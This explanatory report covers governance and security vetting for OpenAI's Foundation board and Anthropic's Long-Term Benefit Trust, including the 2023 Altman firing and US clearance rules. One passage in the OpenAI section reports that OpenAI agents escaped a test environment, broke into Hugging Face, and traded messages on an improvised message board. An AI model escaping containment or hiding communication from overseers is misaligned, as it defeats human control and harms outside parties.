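# Security vetting of OpenAI's nonprofit directors and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust trustees

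## What are OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and what is security vetting?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build large artificial-intelligence models, both answer in part to a small group of people from outside the company. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, that group is the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, it is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose members can choose most of the company's directors. Both arrangements exist so that people other than investors can put the public's interest first when the stakes are high. Most of the foundation's directors and the Trust's members made their careers in business, medicine, law, economics or philanthropy, and only a few in security work.

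Security vetting is any check that a government or private employer runs to decide whether it is safe to trust a person with sensitive information. Almost nobody has written about vetting for these two bodies, so the best guides are the general rules for company boards and the published terms each body works under.

### The OpenAI Foundation's board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In a restructuring announced on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group's equity when the deal closed, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation controls the Group through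 a separate class of stock, Class N, which carries the right to choose the Group's directors.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers at two advocacy organisations, counted ten Foundation directors in September 2026. The chair, Bret Taylor, runs the AI start-up Sierra, and Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) gives the backgrounds of the longer-serving members. Sue Desmond-Hellmann is an oncologist who used to run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman is a litigator and former general counsel of Sony, and Adebayo Ogunlesi is a financier. Zico Kolter heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, is the last remaining member of the board that briefly fired Altman in November 2023. These directors have civilian backgrounds,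 but Paul Nakasone is a retired general who led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that the other two, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined in July 2026. In September the OpenAI Foundation announced another director, Paul Christiano, who until 2021 led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. That makes eleven directors, unless someone has left. A charity has no shareholders to elect its directors, so the Foundation's board fills its own seats, and OpenAI's guide to its structure gives no fixed term.

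The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions on the restructuring. Delaware's had authority because OpenAI is incorporated there, and California's because the charity operates and holds assets there. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the Group's directors, and it also has the power to remove them. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission or governance guidelines, sells itself or its material assets, or creates new stock that votes on directors. The Foundation must notify California at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control or mission.

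The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board handles safety decisions. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with Altman among its leaders (OpenAI, 2024). The committee can now require changes to a model or halt its release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The California terms also provide for a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee an effective approval right over the Group's safety and security actions. Kolter chairs the committee, and D'Angelo, Christiano and Nakasone are members. Nakasone joined it when OpenAI recruited him to the board (OpenAI, 2024).

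Some evidence suggests that the committee uses this power. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its requests for more data had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, counts it in OpenAI's favour but notes that the public still doesn't know which models he meant or what worried the committee.

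### What OpenAI must tell its overseers

Nine of the eleven Foundation directors also sit on the Group's board. Delaware's corporation law lets them, like any director, inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the job. Kolter has no such right at the Group because the conditions keep him off its board, so that at least one overseer owes nothing to the Group's shareholders. Without some further provision, Kolter, who is in charge of safety, would have known less than his colleagues.

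The attorneys general addressed this in the conditions. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair may attend all meetings of the Group's board and its committees. He receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, and any further information they receive on safety and security. The California document has nearly the same wording.

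This right entitles Kolter only to a copy of what reaches the Group's board. If managers never bring a problem to that board, the provision doesn't entitle him to hear about it. He might still learn of it through the committee's general authority to review safety practices, but he would have to know what to ask about.

The Foundation has a wider right on paper. The Group must supply, free of charge, whatever services and resources the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission, including advanced research, AI models and access to the Group's employees. If the two sides can't agree on what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But arrangements for access to research and intellectual property must "preserve the value of the intellectual property", which is the closest the California memorandum comes to a rule about how overseers handle secrets. The memorandum also provides for yearly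 training for people who serve on both boards, but this covers their legal duties of loyalty and care. None of its 28 paragraphs provides for checking a director's background.

Christiano's information rights are less clear than Kolter's. He too will be a non-voting observer on the Group's board, but the two states' conditions give information rights to the committee's chair, so his presumably depend on what the Foundation and the Group have agreed. Delaware also wanted at least two Foundation directors to be off the Group's board within a year of the restructuring, and his appointment brings the number to two. California's text calls for one "current" director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not, though the California Attorney General may well accept him anyway.

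It is harder to say how much information flows in practice. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had noticed agents trading messages on an improvised message board as early as May. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these earlier failures. OpenAI has since put the committee in charge of overseeing the investigation. The committee's members are all part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to disclose whether the committee reviewed the company's contract with the Pentagon. That may be its most useful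 request for vetting, because military work is the most likely to involve classified information.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust is separate from the company. In 2023, Anthropic described it as a body of five "financially disinterested" people, organized as a purpose trust, which serves a stated goal and has no named beneficiaries. Its goal is the same as Anthropic's, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected new members, and each term lasts one year.

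Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust, was the only one of its original five trustees still serving in mid-2026. The other four were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who has now joined OpenAI's Foundation. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In July Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined Shah, Cuéllar and Richard Fontaine, a national-security specialist (Asianet Newsable, *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee later.

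The Trust's power comes from a single share of stock, called Class T. The share has no economic value to the trustees, who can't sell it, but it lets them elect and remove directors of Anthropic. In 2023 Anthropic promised that these directors would make up a majority of the board within four years. The papers it has filed for its stock-market launch, or initial public offering (IPO), keep the promise with a complication. As HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* lays it out, the board has seven seats:

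- The Trust elects three directors by itself.
- Other shareholders, among whom the founders have most of the votes, elect another three.
- The Trust nominates the seventh, but can neither install nor remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

So the Trust's majority depends on a seat over which someone else has a veto. HeadTopics is a republisher and would be weak support alone, but Zvi Mowshowitz, who worked through the filing for his newsletter thezvi, also calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the others. Control of the nominating committee therefore matters a lot. Reuters, in a report that KSL published in October 2026, found that Anthropic is giving a place on the committee to Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Stock-exchange rules would normally require independent directors there,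 but Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's hold over the board makes the company a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. This is slightly odd, because the Trust's own power is the legal ground for giving a founder a say over the Trust's nominee.

The founders decide most other questions. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, the seven co-founders will jointly direct one Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and the public's Class A shares carry the other 49.9% of the vote however many investors buy. The trustees do not run the company either. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they can't dismiss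 Dario Amodei themselves and would have to work through the directors they elect.

Anthropic's original 2023 design lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows as the Trust gains power. Anthropic's reason for including this override was that the structure was an experiment and might need repair. Mowshowitz concludes from the IPO filing that the founders and employees together can still override the Trust. That would fit the 2023 design, since the founders' 50.1% is a bare majority and they would need allies to reach a supermajority. Employees are to receive their own class of stock, Class E, which votes only on limited matters.

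The trustees' right to information looks much weaker than Kolter's. Anthropic has described a right to be notified of certain actions that could significantly alter the corporation or its business, which covers events like a merger but would not obviously cover a worrying test result. Trustees are not directors, so they lack a director's right to inspect the books, and the Trust would have to rely on the narrower inspection rights that Delaware gives to stockholders. News about dangerous models would more naturally go to the board's own safety and risk committee, made up of the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell.

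The job seems to call for more than notice, though. In 2023, Anthropic's example of the Trust's work was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to test models for catastrophic risks and to protect them with "nation-state level security". To judge whether a director was doing enough about theft by a foreign intelligence service, a trustee would have to learn something about the defences, and perhaps about where they fail. Anthropic also expected the board to draw on the trustees' expertise, which suggests conversations that go beyond formal notices. The people talking to the trustees decide how much to tell them in those conversations.

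### Pay and outside interests

"Without equity" is a safer description than "unpaid", the term people often use for members of both bodies. Anthropic's trustees hold no stake through the Class T share, and the company wants to minimise their exposure to its financial performance. A flat fee for a trustee's time would fit these terms, because it would not change with the share price. Anthropic's 2023 description contains neither a fee nor a commitment to pay none.

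OpenAI's guide to its structure gives no figure for its directors' pay. American charities report this on Form 990, a yearly tax return that lists what each director earns from the charity and, in a separate column, from related organisations. Nine Foundation directors also serve the Group and could draw a fee there, which would appear in the second column. A director who takes a fee could still count as independent under the California terms, which define an independent director of the Group as someone outside its staff and management who, in the judgement of the Group's board, has no relationship or interest that could compromise their decisions.

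Outside business interests may well matter more than fees. Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten directors then in office. Altman has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor's company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's Quora and the banks that Vélez and Vince run are large customers. Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Not For Private Gain raises these ties as conflicts of interest rather than espionage risks, but a security investigator would examine much the same list, because money and business relationships are common ways for an outsider to put pressure on someone.

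### Clearances, and two kinds of secret

Someone who never works directly with a model might still need vetting because they may be told sensitive information, such as an unreleased system's ability to break into computer networks or the terms of a military contract. Trustees might also need vetting because they can appoint directors. A foreign government with a hold over a few trustees could get its chosen director onto the board of a leading AI company.

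In the United States the best-known form of vetting is the security clearance, of which there are two kinds. A personnel clearance is the government's decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information, made after investigators look into matters like debts, foreign contacts and criminal history. A facility clearance is a similar decision about a company or other organisation as a whole, not just its building. A company needs one before it can do classified work, and federal rules then determine which of its officials must also hold personnel clearances. Either kind requires a government job or contract that calls for it, so a trustee could not apply for a clearance simply out of caution.

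Eligibility alone doesn't give a person access to classified information. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, also requires a signed non-disclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning a finding that the person requires the specific information to perform or assist in an authorised government function. An admiral with a Top Secret clearance has no right to read about a programme he doesn't work on. By the same logic, a seat on a company's board does not by itself create a need to know, however large the board's responsibilities.

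"Classified" is a narrower term than "secret". Under the same order, officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced, and only if its release could be expected to damage national security. If a company trained a model for itself, the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) don't meet the first condition, even though they may be worth billions of dollars and a foreign state may want them. The company can protect them with encryption, contracts and trade-secret law, but nobody needs a federal clearance to see them, and having a clearance doesn't give anyone the right to see them. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about their design from the moment it exists, even when a private person comes up with it, which could matter to a company that tests its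 models on nuclear questions.

A board committee may need both company secrets and classified information for the same review. Suppose Kolter's committee is reviewing a new model's skill at hacking. OpenAI's own test results are company secrets, which the committee can read under the terms that the attorneys general set. If a government agency has also tested the model and classified its findings, members would need clearances and a need to know before they could read them, and Nakasone's past career would not automatically give him access. Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates advanced models, where his work has included capabilities with national-security implications. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is recusing himself there from all matters that involve OpenAI and from all model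 evaluations. This keeps him from acting for both OpenAI and the government at once, but he still knows what he learned in government work, and if any of it is classified, he may not share it with fellow directors who lack clearances.

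## What did the November 2023 crisis show about a board's access to sensitive information?

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him within five days. The episode probably provides the best public record of what an AI company's board gets to know, because several of the people involved have since testified under oath in a lawsuit. It is weaker evidence about security clearances, since no classified information is known to have been involved.

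On Friday 17 November, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, an AI-policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The four also removed Altman and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chair, from the board. The reason they gave publicly that day concerned information. Fortune (2023) reported the board's statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities".

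Brockman resigned in protest. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive and soon tried to bring Altman back. Time reported that Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own employees, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed the board to reverse its decision. Sutskever later testified that the directors also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He said he opposed the idea and recalled his colleagues being much more supportive, but said it was quickly dropped because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

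On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed, joined by two new directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

### What the directors say nobody told them

Toner has given the fullest account of what the old board didn't know. In a May 2024 podcast interview summarised by PYMNTS, she said the directors learned about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, after it had happened. She repeated this under oath in a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes her as saying, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things."

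Shivon Zilis, another former director, supported Toner's account. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis isn't a neutral witness, since Elon Musk brought the lawsuit and she works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But she and Toner agree that the board wasn't told beforehand, and the dispute is over how much that matters. OpenAI's staff reportedly thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and developers had been able to use its underlying model since March 2022. A manager who expected a minor release might honestly not have thought to tell the board.

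Altman's failure to tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund is harder to explain as an oversight. The $175 million fund invested in young companies, and people naturally assumed that OpenAI owned it. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which draws on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, one director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund was allegedly not paying out to its intended investors. The board learned who owned it only after months of questions. Toner complained that Altman had meanwhile presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

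The most serious item for a board with a safety mission concerned safety reviews. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to approve new models and features before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's reporting, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. More broadly, Toner claims that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions, so directors could not judge how well those processes worked.

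Hagey relied on interviews with insiders, many of whom had taken sides. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who is openly sympathetic to the old board, called her account by far the best researched. It is still journalism, and the safety-committee story depends on it more than the ChatGPT story does.

These episodes would call for different remedies. A rule requiring managers to notify the board of major releases would have covered ChatGPT's launch. An annual declaration of financial interests might have revealed the fund. Neither would have helped with the GPT-4 approvals, because the board received an answer that, if Hagey is right, was wrong. To catch a wrong answer, directors need a way to check it, such as reading the committee's records or speaking to its members.

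### What Sutskever and Murati told them

By the autumn of 2023, the three directors who didn't work at OpenAI, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, had started to get information from people who did. In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had talked to them about Altman's conduct, and that one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, had asked whether he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Sutskever thought Altman should be fired. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, and various lawyers have copies of it.

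He sent the memo on Altman only to those three directors, as a disappearing email. He testified that he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman heard about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did many of the claims around them. One passage described why Altman had left Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, years earlier. Sutskever had the story from Murati, and the memo attributed it to a conversation she had had with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it or spoke to the other executives whose experiences he described. When a lawyer asked him why, he said that it hadn't occurred to him and that he had fully believed what Murati told him.

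This matters most for the safety reviews. The memo included a section on what Altman had said about sending GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, through the Deployment Safety Board. Under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had supported or opposed that. He said he had thought he knew at the time, but only secondhand. He told the lawyers he had not since learned facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

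The memo suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had followed up on this, and didn't recall discussing it with the other directors. He thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

In a recorded deposition played at the trial, Murati said that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others, and that he told one person one thing and the next person the opposite. But she also said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that after the firing she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. She had supplied much of the board's evidence but didn't support its decision to fire him. Her role also made the decision harder to defend publicly, because a board that relies on confidential material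 from a serving executive will find it hard to show its evidence to employees and investors without exposing her.

### The WilmerHale review, and two accounts of the same events

The new board appointed Taylor and Summers to oversee an independent review, and on 8 December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of what they had found:

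- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the firing.
- The board's public statement of 17 November accurately described its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it told investors, customers and partners.
- The board acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.
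- The board had the authority to fire Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale's second finding confirmed that the directors gave their real reasons for firing Altman, which counts in their favour because some people had suspected a hidden motive. But the summary doesn't settle whether Altman had misled them, and it doesn't mention ChatGPT, the startup fund or the GPT-4 approvals.

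The public can't check the summary of WilmerHale's review against a full report. OODAloop (2024) reported that the lawyers had submitted a report, which OpenAI chose not to publish. Two years later, according to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation found that the review had never produced a written report. OpenAI had already rehired Altman when the review began, which gave the new board an obvious interest in a result it could accept. However, Sutskever, who had more reason than most to be suspicious, testified that WilmerHale had interviewed him and that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

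OpenAI has since relied on the review. Taylor told reporters that the firing was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman". When Toner made her claims on the podcast two months later, OpenAI referred reporters to a statement it had already issued. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman's testimony in May 2026 dealt largely with Musk's own wish to control OpenAI, while Musk's lawyers used evidence from Toner, Sutskever and Murati to attack Altman's credibility.

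In a 2024 Economist article quoted in Time, Toner and McCauley argued more broadly that self-regulation by AI companies would prove "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives", and that governments had to step in.

The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Toner mainly claims that the four directors could no longer believe what Altman told them, and WilmerHale also found a loss of trust. But WilmerHale found that safety concerns did not drive the decision, while Toner lists inaccurate statements about safety processes among the reasons the directors lost trust. Both could be right if the directors had no particular dangerous product in mind but no longer believed they would be told about one.

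Testimony in 2025 and 2026 has strengthened the evidence for some of this. Two former directors have sworn that they had no notice of ChatGPT, and Murati has sworn to the behaviour that the memo described. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever told the trial he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the firing. In his deposition, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. This suggests that the crisis grew out of a long-held worry that finally had enough votes behind it, more than out of a sudden discovery.

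Sutskever also qualified one of Toner's complaints. She has said Altman lied to other directors in October 2023 to push her off the board, after she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed that he and Altman had discussed her leaving, but he had supported the idea himself at least once and considered the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. His testimony doesn't settle whether Altman lied to the other directors. Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, so all of this is evidence about the crisis, not a court's ruling on it.

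### What reached the board about security

On the security of OpenAI's own technology, the directors seem to have heard more than they did about its products.

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had stolen no customer data and was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The breach became public only in July 2024, through a New York Times investigation that The Star ran as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

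Published versions of the article differ on whether executives told the board about the hack. *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, includes a clause saying that the executives also informed the directors. That clause is missing from the Star's version. It probably comes from the original, since a newspaper that buys an article is more likely to trim it than to add facts, but how much the directors heard, and when, isn't public.

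At least a couple of the directors then heard about security from an employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's defences were far too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its model weights or key research ideas. The memo was titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", according to a November 2026 Reuters report carried by NDTV. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that he first showed the memo to some colleagues and a few senior managers, most of whom called it helpful. He said that a major security incident occurred a few weeks later, and he then gave the memo to a couple of directors.

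By his account, taking the memo to the board worked at first, and the directors apparently "hassled leadership about security". But within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy with him for going to the board, and he received an official warning from human resources. He said the official he dealt with called it racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI dismissed him for leaking, citing a planning document he had shared with outside researchers. He says the company told him he would have got only a warning for this if it hadn't already warned him about the memo. But an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that his security concerns "did not lead to his separation".

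Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissal, and Aschenbrenner conceded that he had not always been diplomatic. The warning is more relevant to what boards get to know. If it happened as he described, OpenAI disciplined an employee for giving its own directors information about a risk to the company. Patel found this odd and said the company seemed to be treating the board "as if the board were an external actor". No published account names the directors who read the memo. If they were among the three who left in November 2023, they were no longer on the board to defend him when OpenAI dismissed him.

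Aschenbrenner was not the only one to raise concerns about security. Five people familiar with OpenAI's security told Reuters that staff had been taking such concerns to senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched. Staff complained that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, where anyone with access could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, and that much of its research documentation was on Slack, the workplace messaging service, and GitHub, the code-hosting site. Three of the five said the company had not regularly checked the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments in which researchers test new models. After talking to leadership, some employees believed that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

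OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, out of the shared repository, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One source said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. The Reuters report gives few dates for the warnings to the board, so it is unclear how many reached the 2023 directors and how many reached their successors.

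### Was the problem too little information?

People usually conclude from the November 2023 crisis that OpenAI's directors knew too little. The ChatGPT and startup-fund episodes support this, as does one director's chance discovery of the fund's problems. That conclusion may also help explain why the attorneys general secured information rights for Zico Kolter in 2025.

The lesson fits security badly because, if the sources are right, information alone did not get the problems fixed. The board apparently knew about the breach, at least two directors read a memo on the company's weaknesses, and employees brought their worries to the board for years. Yet the five people who spoke to Reuters were still describing many of the same weaknesses in 2026. The directors may have pressed management harder than outsiders know, and some of the weaknesses may be gone by now. But a part-time director who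 reads that a company's code is too widely available has to rely on the people who manage the code to say whether this is true, how much a change would cost and whether they have made it.

By November, the three outside directors had 52 pages of detailed allegations about Altman, far more than most boards see about a chief executive, but they lacked a way to test them. The chief scientist who compiled them had not spoken to the people he wrote about, and WilmerHale found that the board acted without a full inquiry. An experienced board would probably have hired a law firm before the dismissal, not after it. An investigation would have taken weeks, and the directors might reasonably have worried that Altman would find out, but it would have given them something to show Murati when she asked for reasons.

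So the board lacked the means to verify what it was told as much as it lacked information. This conclusion is less comfortable for oversight bodies, because a company can grant access with a clause in an agreement, but a board needs its own staff, time and technical skill to check what managers report.

### Were the secret channels a risk in themselves?

The second lesson, which has some merit, is that informal, secret channels to directors are themselves a security problem. Screenshots of executives' private messages left the systems where the company could protect and log them. A disappearing email leaves recipients with no record to consult when someone challenges a claim, although in this case a copy survived and became an exhibit in the lawsuit. Directors who are used to getting unannounced, self-deleting messages from insiders are also a good target for forged ones. A foreign intelligence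 service could imitate such a message to unsettle an AI company or get a director to open a malicious link. No one is known to have tried this at OpenAI.

The 2023 example is easy to overstate, though. Sutskever was a director, so his memo passed from one board member to three others. It dealt with personal conduct, so a leak could have embarrassed OpenAI but would have been of little technical use to a rival. Aschenbrenner's memo would have been more dangerous if leaked, because a document about weak defences can help an attacker decide where to look. Even so, he was an employee who gave it to his own organisation's directors.

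Both men also went around the normal channels, Sutskever because he believed that the subject of his complaint would suppress it, and Aschenbrenner with some reason too, since he received a warning after he went to the board. The secrecy grew out of the directors' lack of information, and banning such messages without offering an alternative would leave them knowing even less. A better answer is a formal channel that the directors control, with secure devices and a record of who sent what. OpenAI took a step towards one in March 2024, when it announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement who reads the reports. If they go to management first, an executive in Sutskever's position would still have reason to avoid the hotline.

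Ordinary company channels are hardly safe either. The 2023 hacker took details of GPT-4 from Slack channels open to everyone at OpenAI. In October 2026 a security start-up, Cathedral Systems, claimed to have reached Slack channels where Anthropic employees discussed sensitive details of the company's models. Anthropic described a less serious breach, in which the intruders got some business contact information and basic account records.

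### Would vetting have changed anything?

Security vetting would not have changed most of these events. There is no public evidence that any of the 2023 directors gave a secret to a foreign power. Altman didn't cite a lack of vetting as a reason for not telling the board about ChatGPT, and a clearance would not have put the launch on the board's agenda. It also would not have helped Toner find out how many GPT-4 enhancements the safety committee had approved, or led anyone to call the people named in Sutskever's memo.

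The startup fund is a partial exception. Altman was a director as well as the chief executive, so a thorough check of every director's business interests might have revealed in time that he owned the fund. But an ordinary conflict-of-interest questionnaire could have done the same without an investigator, and OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in March 2024.

There is little evidence from 2023 that managers would have told the directors more if the directors had been vetted. By Aschenbrenner's account, the complaint against him was that he had gone to the board and been unconstructive. He did not report anyone objecting that the directors might be unsafe people to tell. It is still plausible that managers would generally feel safer telling things to vetted directors, and this may matter more now that OpenAI's models are better at breaking into computer systems.

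Vetting directors would also not have stopped the spying alleged at OpenAI since the crisis, because the suspect was an employee. In October 2026 federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers, a Saudi national, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. He has not been convicted. If the charge is true, it shows that a foreign interest may want to know what an AI company's leaders discuss, which is a reason to care how directors handle what they hear.

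A clearance might have made a difference after the 2023 breach if OpenAI had reported it. The executives decided by themselves that the hacker had no foreign ties, and as far as the public record shows, the company never called the FBI. The FBI could have compared the intrusion with what the government knew about foreign hacking groups, and some of that information would probably have been classified. A director with a clearance and a need to know might then have been able to learn what the FBI found, while the other directors would have had to rely on management's account.

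## Do United States rules require these directors and trustees to be cleared?

Overseeing an AI company does not by itself require a clearance. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020), Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires some company officials to hold personnel clearances, but only at an organisation that holds a facility clearance or is being considered for one. It does not limit who can sit on the board of a company that does no classified work.

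Five agencies share responsibility for the system: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The Defense Department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles cases for the department and for many civilian agencies.

### How a company comes under the rules

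A company can't apply for its own facility clearance. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, based on specific work that requires access to classified information. The sponsor can do this as early as the bidding stage.

DCSA receives nearly 2,300 sponsorships for facility clearances a year and rejects half of them, according to *The Facility Clearance Process* (2024), its briefing for small businesses. It also rejects more than 70% of the document packages that companies submit, and it issues about 1,200 clearances a year. Reviewers read a company's governance documents to find out who controls it, and they count control "whether exercised or not". This matters for the Foundation and the Trust because both hold large powers that they may seldom use.

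### Who needs a clearance

Three officials must always hold a personnel clearance at the level of the facility clearance:

- The senior management official has ultimate authority over the organisation's operations. This is usually the chief executive.
- The facility security officer runs the security programme.
- The insider threat programme senior official runs the programme for detecting employees who might misuse their access. One person can hold this job and the security officer's.

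All three must be employees and, except in unusual circumstances, US citizens. The senior management official has to stay fully informed about the classified work and can't delegate accountability for it. If OpenAI's operating company held a facility clearance, Sam Altman would be the obvious senior management official. He is also a Foundation director, so at least one of the eleven would probably need a clearance, but he would need it for his job as chief executive, not for his oversight role.

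Part 117 also has a broader category, key management personnel. It includes the three officials and "all other entity officials" who either hold a majority interest or stock in the organisation or have "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide issues" affecting its management, operations or classified contracts. A member of the company's board clearly fits this description.

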